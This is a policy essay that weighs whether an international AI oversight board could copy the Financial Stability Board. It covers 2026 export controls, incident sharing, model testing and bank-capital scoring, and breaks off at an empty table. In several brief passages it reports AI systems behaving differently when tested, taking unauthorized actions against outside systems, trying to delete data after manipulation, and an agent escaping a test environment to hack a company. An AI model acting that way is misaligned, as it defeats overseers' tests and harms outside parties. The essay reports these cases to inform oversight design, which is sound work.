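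Market pressure is likely to work for some AI rules and fail for others. Companies that buy AI may prefer models that have passed a respected test, much as depositors prefer a sound bank. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will care more about performance. In Simmons's terms, safety rules for commercial models may resemble bank capital rules, while limits on dangerous capabilities look more like rules against money laundering. The leading country had to push others to comply with the money laundering rules, but in AI it might not want the limits itself.

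### The American restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The rule applied to citizens of allied countries and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the technology, but it exempted no country. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its published opinions had said that using software remotely was not one.

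Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. A customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department lacked the legal authority, and the withdrawal alone did not settle that question.

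The affair lasted 18 days. Under the FSB's guidelines, an ordinary Plenary meeting should have 40 days' notice, so an AI board with similar guidelines could have responded only through an emergency call.

Even such a call might have been useful, because the facts were in dispute. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is correct, the order cut off allies without denying China the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but testing institutes in several countries could have checked it within days, and the United States would have given up little by letting them.

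The order also damaged the kind of bargain that would hold an AI board together. In Altman's plan, countries that follow the rules get access to AI. After June, a government would have to consider that it could follow every rule and still lose access overnight. In the two-state example, this reduces what the states gain from both being strict, so each needs more confidence in the other before it commits.

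Allied governments, however, did not turn away from Washington. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) described the order as a shock to the G7 leaders who met at Evian a few days later. (He called it an executive order, but it was a letter to one company.) He also thought that all of them, including President Trump, wanted to prevent China from winning the AI race. Competing with a common rival can keep allies together, but it also makes it harder to admit that rival to the group.

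### Rivalry over chips

Withdrawing the June order did not ease the contest with China. On 15 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. According to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), the rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies use chips they could not legally buy.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to other countries under an American arms embargo. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,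 except for qualifying American companies.

Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore all belong to the FSB and would be natural members of an AI board. They would sit alongside the United States, which controls their supply of chips, and China, whose companies are the reason for the controls. A proposal to monitor large data centers might be sensible on safety grounds, but the Chinese delegate would suspect that the United States wanted the information to enforce its export rules. China would then have good reason to block the proposal, and a consensus rule would let it.

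### Why both countries stay in the FSB

Supporters of an AI board can reply that the United States and China have both remained in the FSB throughout their rivalry. American officials have stayed active since the dispute over climate. The FSB's *Organisation Chart* (2025) lists Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve as chair of the committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation in July 2025. The FSB's 2026 program includes a peer review of China. In March 2026 Bailey wrote in the FSB's annual report that members were still finding common ground despite greater fragmentation.

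The chip rule supports this reply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury also sits with Chinese officials in the FSB, so one department can evidently restrict China's access to technology while cooperating with China on financial stability.

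But the two countries give up very little by belonging to the FSB. Its decisions do not bind them, and either can block new work it dislikes, as the United States seems to have done on climate. The United States left other climate groups around the same time, so its decision to stay in the FSB suggests that it values the institution. Continued membership is weaker evidence about whether either government would accept a decision that hurt it.

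The subject under discussion matters even more. American and Chinese officials can discuss bank failures because neither country expects to gain an advantage over the other by having weaker banks. They can leave their arguments about chips and military power to other channels, but those arguments would be central to an AI board's work. The FSB also had years to build working habits before the rivalry became so intense, whereas an AI board would have to start in the middle of it.

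The precedent is therefore good evidence that both countries might join an AI board and stay in it. How much they could agree on there would vary by subject, depending on what a country could gain by being lax alone:

| Subject | Gain from being lax alone | Prospect of consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against biological weapons in public models | Slightly lower costs for developers | Good |
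| Warnings about serious accidents | Less embarrassment, and perhaps time to fix the fault quietly | Fair |
| Limits on offensive cyber abilities | Better tools for spying and war | Poor |
| Slowing the development of stronger models | Possibly a lasting lead | Very poor without inspection |

An AI board could start with biological safeguards and accident warnings. A slowdown would have to wait for a deal between the United States and China, with some way for each to check the other's compliance. The 1987 agreement on bank capital also began with two countries, the United States and Britain, but they were close allies with similar worries about their banks and could trust each other without inspections.

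## Spotting shared risks and exchanging confidential information

Warnings about serious accidents are among the few kinds of AI information that rival governments might agree to share. Someone has to collect and assess the information, and governments need rules on who may see it. In finance, an FSB committee pools data on the whole financial system, while small groups of authorities exchange confidential information about individual banks.

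### From scattered data to a shared warning

The FSB's Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities looks for weaknesses that a shock could turn into a crisis. Typical examples are heavy borrowing and funds that let investors withdraw money faster than the fund can sell its assets. Officials cannot predict most shocks, but they can often see the borrowing beforehand. The FSB's *Promoting global financial stability* (2025) describes one such shock in April 2025, when a sharp rise in American tariffs set off a spike in market volatility.

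Most of the committee's material comes from its members, whose central banks and supervisors already monitor their own markets. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) adds its own analysis and the views of private-sector experts. A technical subcommittee, the Analytical Group on Vulnerabilities, discusses new risks. The committee then decides which ones matter, reports them to the Plenary, and alerts the standard-setting body or FSB committee that could act on them. The FSB publishes a short version in the press release after each in-person Plenary meeting, according to its *Vulnerabilities Assessment* page.

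Under the framework it adopted for this work, the FSB (2021) asks officials to scan the system methodically, allow for differences among countries, and use common definitions of terms such as "shock" and "resilience". Officials sort global vulnerabilities into those that matter now, those that may matter within two to three years, and those that may matter later (XBRL International, *Financial Stability Board launches surveillance framework*, 2021). The list therefore includes risks that are not yet urgent. But no formula turns the data into a warning, so the result still depends on the officials' judgment.

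The FSB and the IMF also run the Early Warning Exercise, which considers less likely but more damaging scenarios. Officials present the results privately to finance ministers and central bank governors at the IMF's spring and autumn meetings. Because these presentations are private, officials can speak more frankly about particular countries, but outsiders cannot check how often the warnings prove right.

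A separate exercise covers nonbanks, such as investment funds and insurers, which hold about half of the world's financial assets. Members have sent in national balance-sheet data every year since 2011. The FSB totals these data and identifies activities with bank-like risks, such as funding long-term loans with money that investors can withdraw at short notice. It scheduled the 2026 results for release as a dashboard in December.

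Totals like these show how large a sector is, but not who owes what to whom. A figure for all insurers would hardly have revealed AIG's swaps. The FSB found the gaps serious enough to set up a Nonbank Data Task Force in 2025, chaired by Bailey. The task force is starting with investors who trade government bonds using borrowed money. If financial authorities still lack such data 16 years after the FSB's creation, an AI board should expect to work with poor data for a long time.

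### Secrets about a single bank

The supervisors of an international bank meet in a supervisory college to compare their views of the bank's capital, management and risks. They can also plan joint inspections. The college is led by the home supervisor, from the country where the bank has its head office, and includes the host supervisors, who oversee the bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries. Colleges mainly deal with banks that are still healthy.

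A crisis management group prepares for the bank's failure. It also includes central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that wind up failed banks, because a failure may require public money and special legal powers. The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, its 2011 standard for handling failing firms, calls for such a group for every bank whose failure would endanger the global financial system.

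The authorities in a group are supposed to sign a cooperation agreement specific to that bank. It sets out what each will do in normal times and in a crisis, and which national laws allow them to share information. The home authority should tell the hosts promptly about serious trouble and consult them before taking a major step, and the hosts should do the same in return.

Bank supervisors normally have a legal duty of secrecy, so they need an exception in domestic law to send a bank's data abroad. The receiving authority has to protect the data under its own secrecy rules, use them only for the agreed purpose and ask the sender before passing them on. Authorities can limit the most sensitive data to their top officials. An information-sharing agreement cannot override domestic law, so a country whose courts or parliament could force disclosure may receive less information.

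These arrangements reduce delay and legal doubt, but they do not remove conflicts of interest. The supervisors of Kaupthing and Fortis were in touch with their foreign counterparts in 2008, but it did not help much. Cooperation was more useful in the case of Credit Suisse. Swiss, British and American authorities used the bank's crisis management group to prepare for its possible failure in the months before it collapsed in March 2023.

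The FSB is reviewing how it prepares for crises. In November 2026 its members agreed to tie this work more closely to the vulnerabilities they identify, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. The people who spot risks and those who plan for failures have evidently worked too far apart. An AI board could avoid this by giving both jobs to the same committee.

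### A common form for incidents

A bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities, each with its own form and definitions. In 2025 the FSB finalized a common form, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It covers cyberattacks and other operational failures, and has fields for an incident's cause, its effects and the firm's response. Firms can update a report as they learn more. Countries choose how much of FIRE to adopt and keep their own rules on what firms must report and how soon. FIRE does not create a central database.

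Comparable reports help authorities notice patterns. Suppose one software fault causes six outages a year, spread evenly over twelve countries. Each authority sees one outage every two years and will probably put it down to bad luck. Someone with all twelve countries' reports would see an outage every two months and look for a common cause.

Failures of AI trading systems may already be going unnoticed in this way. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) points out that financial firms report such failures to their regulators in confidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and volunteers, so they miss many of these failures. The paper proposes a semi-public database that only regulators could add to. It would record trades by AI systems that moved a price by more than 5 percent, or moved trading volume more than 20 percent from its 30-day average.

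The database Gupta and colleagues propose would protect firms by giving percentages instead of amounts and leaving out dates. But an authority needs dates to see that five firms failed on the same morning, the kind of event a stability board worries about most. Gupta and colleagues tested their design on 2,999 invented incidents. The results suggest that analysts could find patterns in such records, but they don't show that regulators would supply them.

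### What the FSB was watching before Mythos

The FSB's 2024 report on AI and financial stability named four main concerns: dependence on a few suppliers, firms that trade alike because they use similar models, cyberattacks, and errors from poor models or data. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) reported that authorities' monitoring of AI was "still at an early stage". Authorities lacked data and classified AI uses in different ways. The FSB suggested direct and proxy indicators of AI adoption that they could use.

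The 2025 report also examined generative AI's dependence on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models. It proposed indicators of how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could find a substitute. The substitution problem arose in practice in June 2026, when Anthropic shut down two models after the American order.

The indicators mainly covered financial firms' own use of AI. Someone with a powerful model could still attack a bank that uses no AI, and the bank's usage figures would not reflect that risk. The FSB had listed the right danger in 2024, but the indicators it proposed a year later could not show when a new model would make that danger much worse.

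### How news of Mythos reached financial authorities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because of the model's hacking ability, gave access only to organizations it selected, which would use the model to secure their software. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used programs, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. Anthropic therefore knew what the model could do before the financial authorities did.

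The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and described a step change in AI's cyber capabilities. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury advised financial firms to prepare by repairing vulnerabilities faster, controlling suppliers more closely and improving their recovery plans, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. A country without a testing institute would have had to rely on Anthropic or another government for such an assessment.

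The FSB began asking its members about Mythos in April. In May, Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB on what the model was finding. The FSB and Anthropic declined to comment on these contacts, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. On 1 June, the Plenary discussed powerful frontier models as a new risk, and the FSB warned that rushed or badly executed software repairs could add to the problems.

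The Bank of England was probably among the best-informed financial authorities, since the UK government had a testing institute and the Bank's governor chaired the FSB. Yet its deputy governor admitted in *Agents of change* at the end of June that "We were surprised this Spring" (Breeden, 2026).

The episode showed that the FSB is better at spreading news of a capability than at discovering it. The FSB took up the issue within weeks because its members already had a committee and a regular meeting. But it had to ask for a briefing, whereas a bank supervisor could have demanded one from a bank. The warning came from Anthropic, which had chosen to hold its model back. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone without comment, some authorities might have learned of its abilities only when the first attacks came.

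Bailey raised the matter with the G20 in a letter dated 28 August. He wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for attacks or outages that hit several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

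Bailey's October letter listed AI, government bond markets and private credit as risks to the financial system. According to the press release reprinted in Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026), the letter also introduced the final sound practices for financial firms and said that safe AI adoption would stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. Those practices would help only indirectly with a model like Mythos because the FSB did not design them for the risks of frontier models, as FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) noted.

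In November the Plenary stated that advanced models had increased the risks to the financial system, and it made AI a priority for 2027. Members also worried about the surge in borrowing to pay for AI investment, 日本時事新聞 reported, whereas a year earlier they had worried about the prices of AI-related securities. The FSB's usual methods suit debt and prices, because its members can read the records of both, but are much less useful for judging what a model can do.

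Seven months from first inquiries to a stated priority is fast for a body that works by consensus, but AI is developing faster. Breeden cited estimates that the length of software task the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, that length would grow about 2.8-fold in the six months between the FSB's notes on vulnerabilities, and eightfold in a year.

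### Why a model is harder to measure than a bank

Banks must by law publish accounts in a standard form. Auditors check them, and supervisors can inspect a bank's records and punish false reporting. The figures can still mislead, as Lehman's did, but officials in different countries broadly agree on what a capital ratio is.

Testers have to measure a model's capabilities by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes, because the developer cannot look them up in its records. The score depends on the tools, time and computing power the testers allow the model. A good score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a bad score may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to use it. Tests also go out of date once models solve nearly all the tasks, and officials cannot easily compare scores from a new test with the old ones.

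A single test can also mislead. A model might become much better at exploiting software flaws while hardly improving at finding them, so a finance minister would need both results to judge how serious the risk is.

Breeden cited evidence that some models also behave differently in tests than in real use. This may be because they can detect when they are being tested. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in real use.

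An AI model that recognizes a test may behave more safely than usual, much as banks shrink their balance sheets just before the end of a quarter to look safer. Bank supervisors can deal with this by asking for daily averages. AI testers have no equally simple remedy, but they can make the tests more realistic, study the model's internal workings and compare the results with its behavior in ordinary use.

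An AI board could benefit from exchanging test results even if they are unreliable, because testers who compare methods can find out why their results differ. Unreliability is a stronger argument against publishing a single safety score for each model, which would look far more precise than it was. The board could start by sharing information about serious incidents, which doesn't require an agreed scale of capability.

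### What to collect and who should see it

An AI board would need information about at least three things: incidents, test results and the computing power developers use to train and run their models.

| Information | What members would report | Who would see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Attacks using AI, serious faults and cases of a model escaping control | All members, with a summary for the public | Firms may miss incidents or hide them |
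| Test results | Scores, along with the tools, time and safeguards used in the test | Testing institutes and selected authorities, with a short assessment for all members | Tests change, and models may recognize them |
| Compute | The approximate size and location of the largest training runs | The home government, with broad ranges for all members | Better methods get more ability from the same computing power |

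Information about compute would be the hardest to obtain because of rivalry over chips. Compute is also only a proxy, like some of the FSB's indicators of AI adoption. Information about incidents looks more promising. Martin reports that models took unauthorized actions against outside systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. With a shared incident file, the others might have checked their own test setups after the first case.

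Developers will hesitate to report their own mistakes. Gupta and colleagues describe a partial solution from aviation. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses without fear of disciplinary action, except in cases of gross negligence. Governments could offer AI developers similar protection for prompt reports and punish those that conceal an incident. The protection would have to exclude recklessness, or a developer could excuse any shortcut by reporting it.

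Some secrets need not leave the organization that holds them. Developers want to protect their models and training methods, while governments want to keep usable attack methods from criminals and rivals. For most decisions, officials need to know only that a model can break into a well-defended network without help, not the steps it took.

Information about unrepaired software flaws needs even more care. The people who can fix a flaw should learn the details first, since every additional copy could leak. Breeden warns that attackers may study even a published repair to work out what the flaw was. The board's secretariat should therefore keep a list of who holds which information, without collecting the dangerous details itself.

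Removing names would protect developers less than it protects banks, because there are so few leading developers that officials could identify the company from a release date or a single unusual ability. Protecting them would require legal limits on who may read a report and what they may do with it, like those in the agreements for individual banks.

### A group of authorities for each developer

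A developer's group could resemble a supervisory college and a crisis management group combined, because a model can turn from a successful product into an emergency overnight. The home government would take the chair. For Anthropic this would be the United States, probably through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the other members might be Britain, the EU and Japan. Each would send its testing institute and an agency with the power to restrict a model. The group could work as follows:

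1. Before a major release, the developer gives the members' testing institutes access to the model.
2. The institutes compare their results and the conditions of their tests.
3. If a result crosses a line that the group agreed in advance, the chair warns the authorities responsible for banks, power grids and other likely targets.
4. After the release, members send one another incident reports in a common format.
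5. In an emergency, the chair calls the others within hours and consults them before ordering a withdrawal.

With such a warning, the FSB would not have had to ask Anthropic for a briefing in May. The Commerce Department would also have had to consult allied governments before its June order, though it could still have gone ahead against their advice. G7 leaders laid some groundwork at Evian in June 2026 when, according to Breeden, they asked their group of financial cyber experts to share more information in light of frontier models.

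The home government is the weak point, because it may have a strong reason to tell its partners late or not at all. It may see a new hacking ability as a weapon, or want its own spies to use the flaws a model has found before anyone repairs them. A written agreement would not remove that reason, just as it would not have given Iceland the money to pay Kaupthing's German depositors.

Host countries therefore need their own source of information. Britain's institute tested Mythos without waiting for an international body, but a developer can withdraw voluntary access. Here too, hosts could make access for their testers a condition of selling a model in their markets, though this would not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

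The United States and China would probably not admit each other to the groups for their own developers. Finance has no single group for all banks, and an AI board could also let membership vary by group, with each group passing only short assessments to the full board. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Foreign institutes can test these models without permission, but no group could withdraw them.

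Open models also limit how long a warning stays useful. Breeden estimated that they trail the most advanced closed models by perhaps four to eight months, and noted that users can break their safeguards. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, banks and software companies may have about that long before attackers can download an open model with a similar ability. If authorities take a month to arrange a briefing, they use up an eighth to a quarter of that time.

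## Writing common standards, with the largest banks as the worked case

Once authorities have a warning, they must decide what to require of the firms concerned. In finance, they often do this through an international standard. The standards for the largest banks show the whole process, from a G20 request in 2009 to requirements that China's banks need not fully meet until 2028.

### From the G20's request to the Key Attributes

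In 2008 governments had no good way to deal with a giant failing bank. An ordinary bankruptcy could spread losses across the world, as Lehman's did. A rescue put taxpayers' money at risk and led investors to expect another one. When investors expect a government to rescue a bank because it is "too big to fail", they lend to it too cheaply, and it can then take bigger risks at public expense.

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders asked the FSB to propose remedies by October 2010. The FSB delivered a framework, which the leaders endorsed in November 2010. In July 2011 the FSB and the Basel Committee published detailed drafts and gave the public about six weeks to comment. Economists working for the two bodies estimated how higher capital requirements would affect lending and growth, and expected only a slight slowdown while banks adjusted. The leaders endorsed the final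 package in November 2011.

One part of the package was the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes, which lists twelve features that a country's system for handling failing financial firms should have. The most important is an authority with the legal power to:

- replace the firm's managers;
- sell the business, or move its vital parts to a temporary "bridge" bank;
- stop the firm's trading partners, for a short time, from canceling contracts because it has entered resolution;
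- cancel some of the firm's debts or turn them into shares, a step known as bail-in.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 70 of deposits, 20 of long-term debt and 10 of shareholders' money. It then loses 15. The authority cancels the old shares, writes off 5 of the debt and turns another 8 into new shares. The bank now has assets of 85, against 70 of deposits, 7 of debt and 8 of shareholders' money. It can stay open, the depositors have lost nothing, and the bondholders own it. Under the Key Attributes, creditors should also not lose more than they would have in an ordinary liquidation.

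Bail-in works only if the bank has enough debt of the right kind. The 2011 package did not specify how much, and the G20 returned to the question two years later. The authorities also have to be willing to use the power. In 2023, the Swiss authorities chose a takeover for Credit Suisse instead.

### How the FSB and the Basel Committee divide the work

According to *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, the Committee's rules make the largest banks less likely to fail by requiring them to hold more capital, while the FSB leads the work on limiting the damage if one fails anyway. The FSB therefore wrote the Key Attributes, and the Committee wrote the formula for identifying global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the world financial system.

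The two bodies work together on the annual list of G-SIBs:

1. Banks give their supervisors data on their business, and the supervisors pass the data to the Committee.
2. The Committee calculates each bank's score.
3. Supervisors can propose adjustments for individual banks.
4. The Committee makes recommendations to the FSB.
5. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision, in consultation with the Committee.

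The FSB publishes the list each November. The Basel Committee (2025) releases the underlying figures alongside it, so banks and outsiders can check the arithmetic.

Any adjustment needs strong justification, and how strong depends on who proposes it. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for a foreign supervisor. The Committee evidently expects supervisors to favor their own banks and be harder on foreign rivals, and an AI board could expect the same of governments with leading developers.

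### Scoring a bank

The Committee scores a bank on how much damage its failure would do, regardless of how likely it is to fail, so a careful bank and a reckless one with the same business get the same score. The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent. The right-hand column gives figures for an invented bank.

| Category | What the indicators measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
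| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities across borders | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to and by other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, trading volume and help in issuing securities | 100 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 250 |

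For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiplies by 10,000 to get the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The Committee averages the indicators in each category, giving two of the four substitutability indicators half the weight of the other two. It caps the substitutability score at 500 because banks that dominate payments or custody had been scoring higher than it intended.

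The overall score is the average of the five categories:

(200 + 150 + 300 + 100 + 250) ÷ 5 = 200

A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points. The Basel Committee sorts G-SIBs into buckets, each with a surcharge that the bank must hold in common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first:

| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
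| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a weight for its risk, so a safe government bond counts for much less than a typical business loan. If the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of $800 billion, its surcharge of 1 percent comes to $8 billion. Another 30 points would move it up a bucket and raise the surcharge to $12 billion. The bank therefore has a reason to limit its growth, or at least to stay just below the threshold for the next bucket.

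The Basel Committee adds a second buffer, set at half the surcharge rate and applied to the bank's total exposure without risk weights. The invented bank would need a $10 billion buffer on an exposure of $2,000 billion. The same capital can count toward both the surcharge and this buffer.

The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), JPMorgan Chase is alone in the 2.5 percent bucket, five banks are at 2 percent, seven are at 1.5 percent and 16 are in the lowest bucket. The top bucket is empty. Only two banks moved, with BNP Paribas going up to 2 percent and Mitsubishi UFJ going down to 1 percent.

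A higher surcharge takes effect about two years after the date of the data used to set it. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used data from the end of 2024 to set surcharges that apply from January 2027. This delay does little harm in banking because the list barely changes from year to year.

Because the scores are based on shares, none would change if every bank doubled in size, even though the whole system would be twice as large. The Basel Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, the scores of all the others change too.

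### How much a bank must be able to lose

In September 2013 the G20 asked the FSB how much loss-absorbing capacity the largest banks needed. The FSB proposed a minimum of 16 to 20 percent of risk-weighted assets in a draft of November 2014. Over the following year the Basel Committee estimated how much new debt banks would have to issue, and a group of experts led by the BIS studied the likely cost to the economy. The FSB published the final standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) in November 2015.

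TLAC consists of capital and long-term debt that authorities can write down or convert without touching deposits. A G-SIB must hold at least 18 percent of its risk-weighted assets or 6.75 percent of its leverage exposure, whichever is larger. For the invented bank:

- 18 percent of $800 billion is $144 billion.
- 6.75 percent of $2,000 billion is $135 billion.

The minimum is therefore $144 billion. The bank must also meet its capital buffers on top of the risk-weighted minimum. The ordinary Basel III buffer of 2.5 percent and the surcharge of 1 percent together add $28 billion, for a total of $172 billion.

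The leverage test guards against risk weights that can be wrong. Before 2008, banks treated highly rated mortgage securities as nearly riskless. A bank holding mostly such assets would have small risk-weighted assets and so a low TLAC minimum under the risk-weighted test, but the leverage test would still count every dollar of exposure. The leverage test is stricter when risk-weighted assets fall below 37.5 percent of exposure. The invented bank is at 40 percent, so the two tests give similar minimums.

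The standard also addresses the problem Lehman's foreign subsidiaries faced when the parent stopped sending cash. A G-SIB must place loss-absorbing resources in its important foreign subsidiaries in advance, equal to 75 to 90 percent of what each would need if it were a separate group. Host countries then have less reason to seize local assets as soon as the bank shows signs of trouble. The parent keeps the rest to send wherever losses occur.

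### A common result by different methods

The FSB set the amount of TLAC but let countries choose how to ensure that the right creditors take losses first. American banks issue the debt from a holding company, whose creditors lose money before those of the bank beneath it. Germany changed the order of claims in its insolvency law, while France created a new class of bank debt. A single method would have forced some countries to rewrite their insolvency law or reorganize their banks, and they could have blocked the standard to avoid doing so.

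The Key Attributes allow similar flexibility. They require an authority with certain powers, but a country can give those powers to its central bank, its bank supervisor or a separate agency. The Financial Stability Board describes the post-crisis reforms as a common baseline that countries can fit to their own circumstances.

Countries can also set stricter rules. The American TLAC rule of 2016 set the leverage test at 7.5 percent, which would raise the invented bank's minimum to $150 billion. The BIS argues that a common minimum prevents a race to the bottom while leaving authorities free to exceed it. In 2025 BIS data, the average total capital requirement for banks ranged from almost 12 percent in one jurisdiction to almost 17 percent in another, partly because some countries have more systemically important banks.

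A government can easily relax rules that exceed the minimum, because doing so does not break the international standard. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated in March that a proposed change to the American G-SIB surcharge would cut the common equity requirements of the largest banks by 3.8 percent. The change was still a proposal in July, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The G-SIB list sets only a minimum for such requirements, and even that minimum depends on national law.

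An AI board could use the same approach. It might agree that no public model may give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and let each country choose how to test for this. But "serious help" has no agreed measure, whereas 18 percent of risk-weighted assets means roughly the same thing in Paris and New York. A country could choose an easy test and report that all its models had passed. The board would need at least a few tests that every country ran in the same way, though countries could add others.

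Some results are easier to measure. A standard could require hospitals, banks and power companies to be able to replace any AI model within a fixed number of hours, in case of another shutdown like the one in June 2026. The replacement could be a second supplier's model, an open model on their own computers, or trained staff. Inspectors in any country could test this with a drill. Such a standard may be the closest AI equivalent to TLAC, because it would let a supplier fail, or a government withdraw a dangerous model, without stopping essential services.

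An AI version of the Key Attributes would give each country an authority with the legal power to suspend a model, order the developer to keep records, and let critical users finish urgent work under supervision. Governments could draft such laws now, before they agree on how to measure danger. The Key Attributes likewise describe the powers an authority should have, and leave it mostly to the authority to judge when to use them.

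### Nine years for banks, four months for AI guidance

The rules for the largest banks took most of a decade to come fully into force, while the FSB went from a public draft to final guidance on AI in financial firms in four months.

| Text | Request or start | Draft for comment | Final text | In full force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-SIB surcharge | September 2009 | July 2011 | November 2011 | January 2019 |
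| TLAC | September 2013 | November 2014 | November 2015 | January 2022, or 2028 for banks from emerging economies |
| Sound practices on AI | Late 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 | Never, because they are voluntary |

Writing the bank rules took about two years each time. The remaining time went to domestic rule-making and a phase-in that gave banks time to raise money. Even a revision can be slow. The Committee agreed on changes to the G-SIB formula in July 2018 and first used the new version for data from the end of 2021. Parts of Basel III have taken even longer.

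The FSB's AI guidance consists of 12 practices. Four concern the governance of the whole firm, six the development and use of AI systems, and two cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, point out that the FSB collected methods that leading firms already used. It could therefore skip the slow steps of negotiating a minimum and waiting for parliaments to act. The FSB (2026) called the draft a "menu" from which firms could choose, and it stated in June that the practices were not meant to establish an international standard.

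In one case study, a bank's tool for drafting loan proposals cut the work from more than a day to 15 minutes, but extracted financial data with only about 80 percent accuracy. Another bank postponed a trading model because it did not consistently beat the simpler model already in use. At a large life insurer, testers manipulated AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

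The FSB's June draft suggested that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the FSB dropped this from the final version in October. It now warns that AI agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) attributes the stricter advice on agents to the comments the FSB received, growing interest from firms and the particular risks of agents. While the draft was open for comment in July, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though the FSB did not name this incident as a reason for the changes.

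If countries had already written the June text into law, removing the bad advice would have taken much longer. But a bank can ignore the October text without penalty. Freas and colleagues expect supervisors to draw on the practices when they examine firms, which would give the practices some force. Supervisors could do this quickly because they already have power over banks.

The last practice is for firms to manage the risks of outside AI suppliers, but banks told the FSB that they often know little about a supplier's training data or model. A bank remains legally responsible for what the supplier's tool does, even though it may be one of thousands of customers and unable to make the developer disclose this information. Only a standard for developers would reliably get it to banks.

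An AI standard need not take nine years, because a developer could arrange an outside test in weeks, whereas banks needed time to issue hundreds of billions of dollars in new debt. The two years of drafting are the bigger worry. At the four-month doubling rate that Breeden cited, the software tasks that the best models can complete would become roughly 90 times longer in the 26 months between the Pittsburgh request and the final Key Attributes. They would double in length even between the draft and final versions of the sound practices.

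An AI board could publish voluntary practices within months, then ask members to make the most successful ones compulsory. The board would learn early what works, and developers would have time to prepare. But members might stop at the voluntary stage. To prevent this, they could agree at the start on a date by which each practice becomes a standard or the board explains publicly why it has not.

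### Scoring AI developers like banks

An AI board could use the same arithmetic to list the developers that every government should watch. The table gives scores for two invented developers, again in basis points of the total for all developers.

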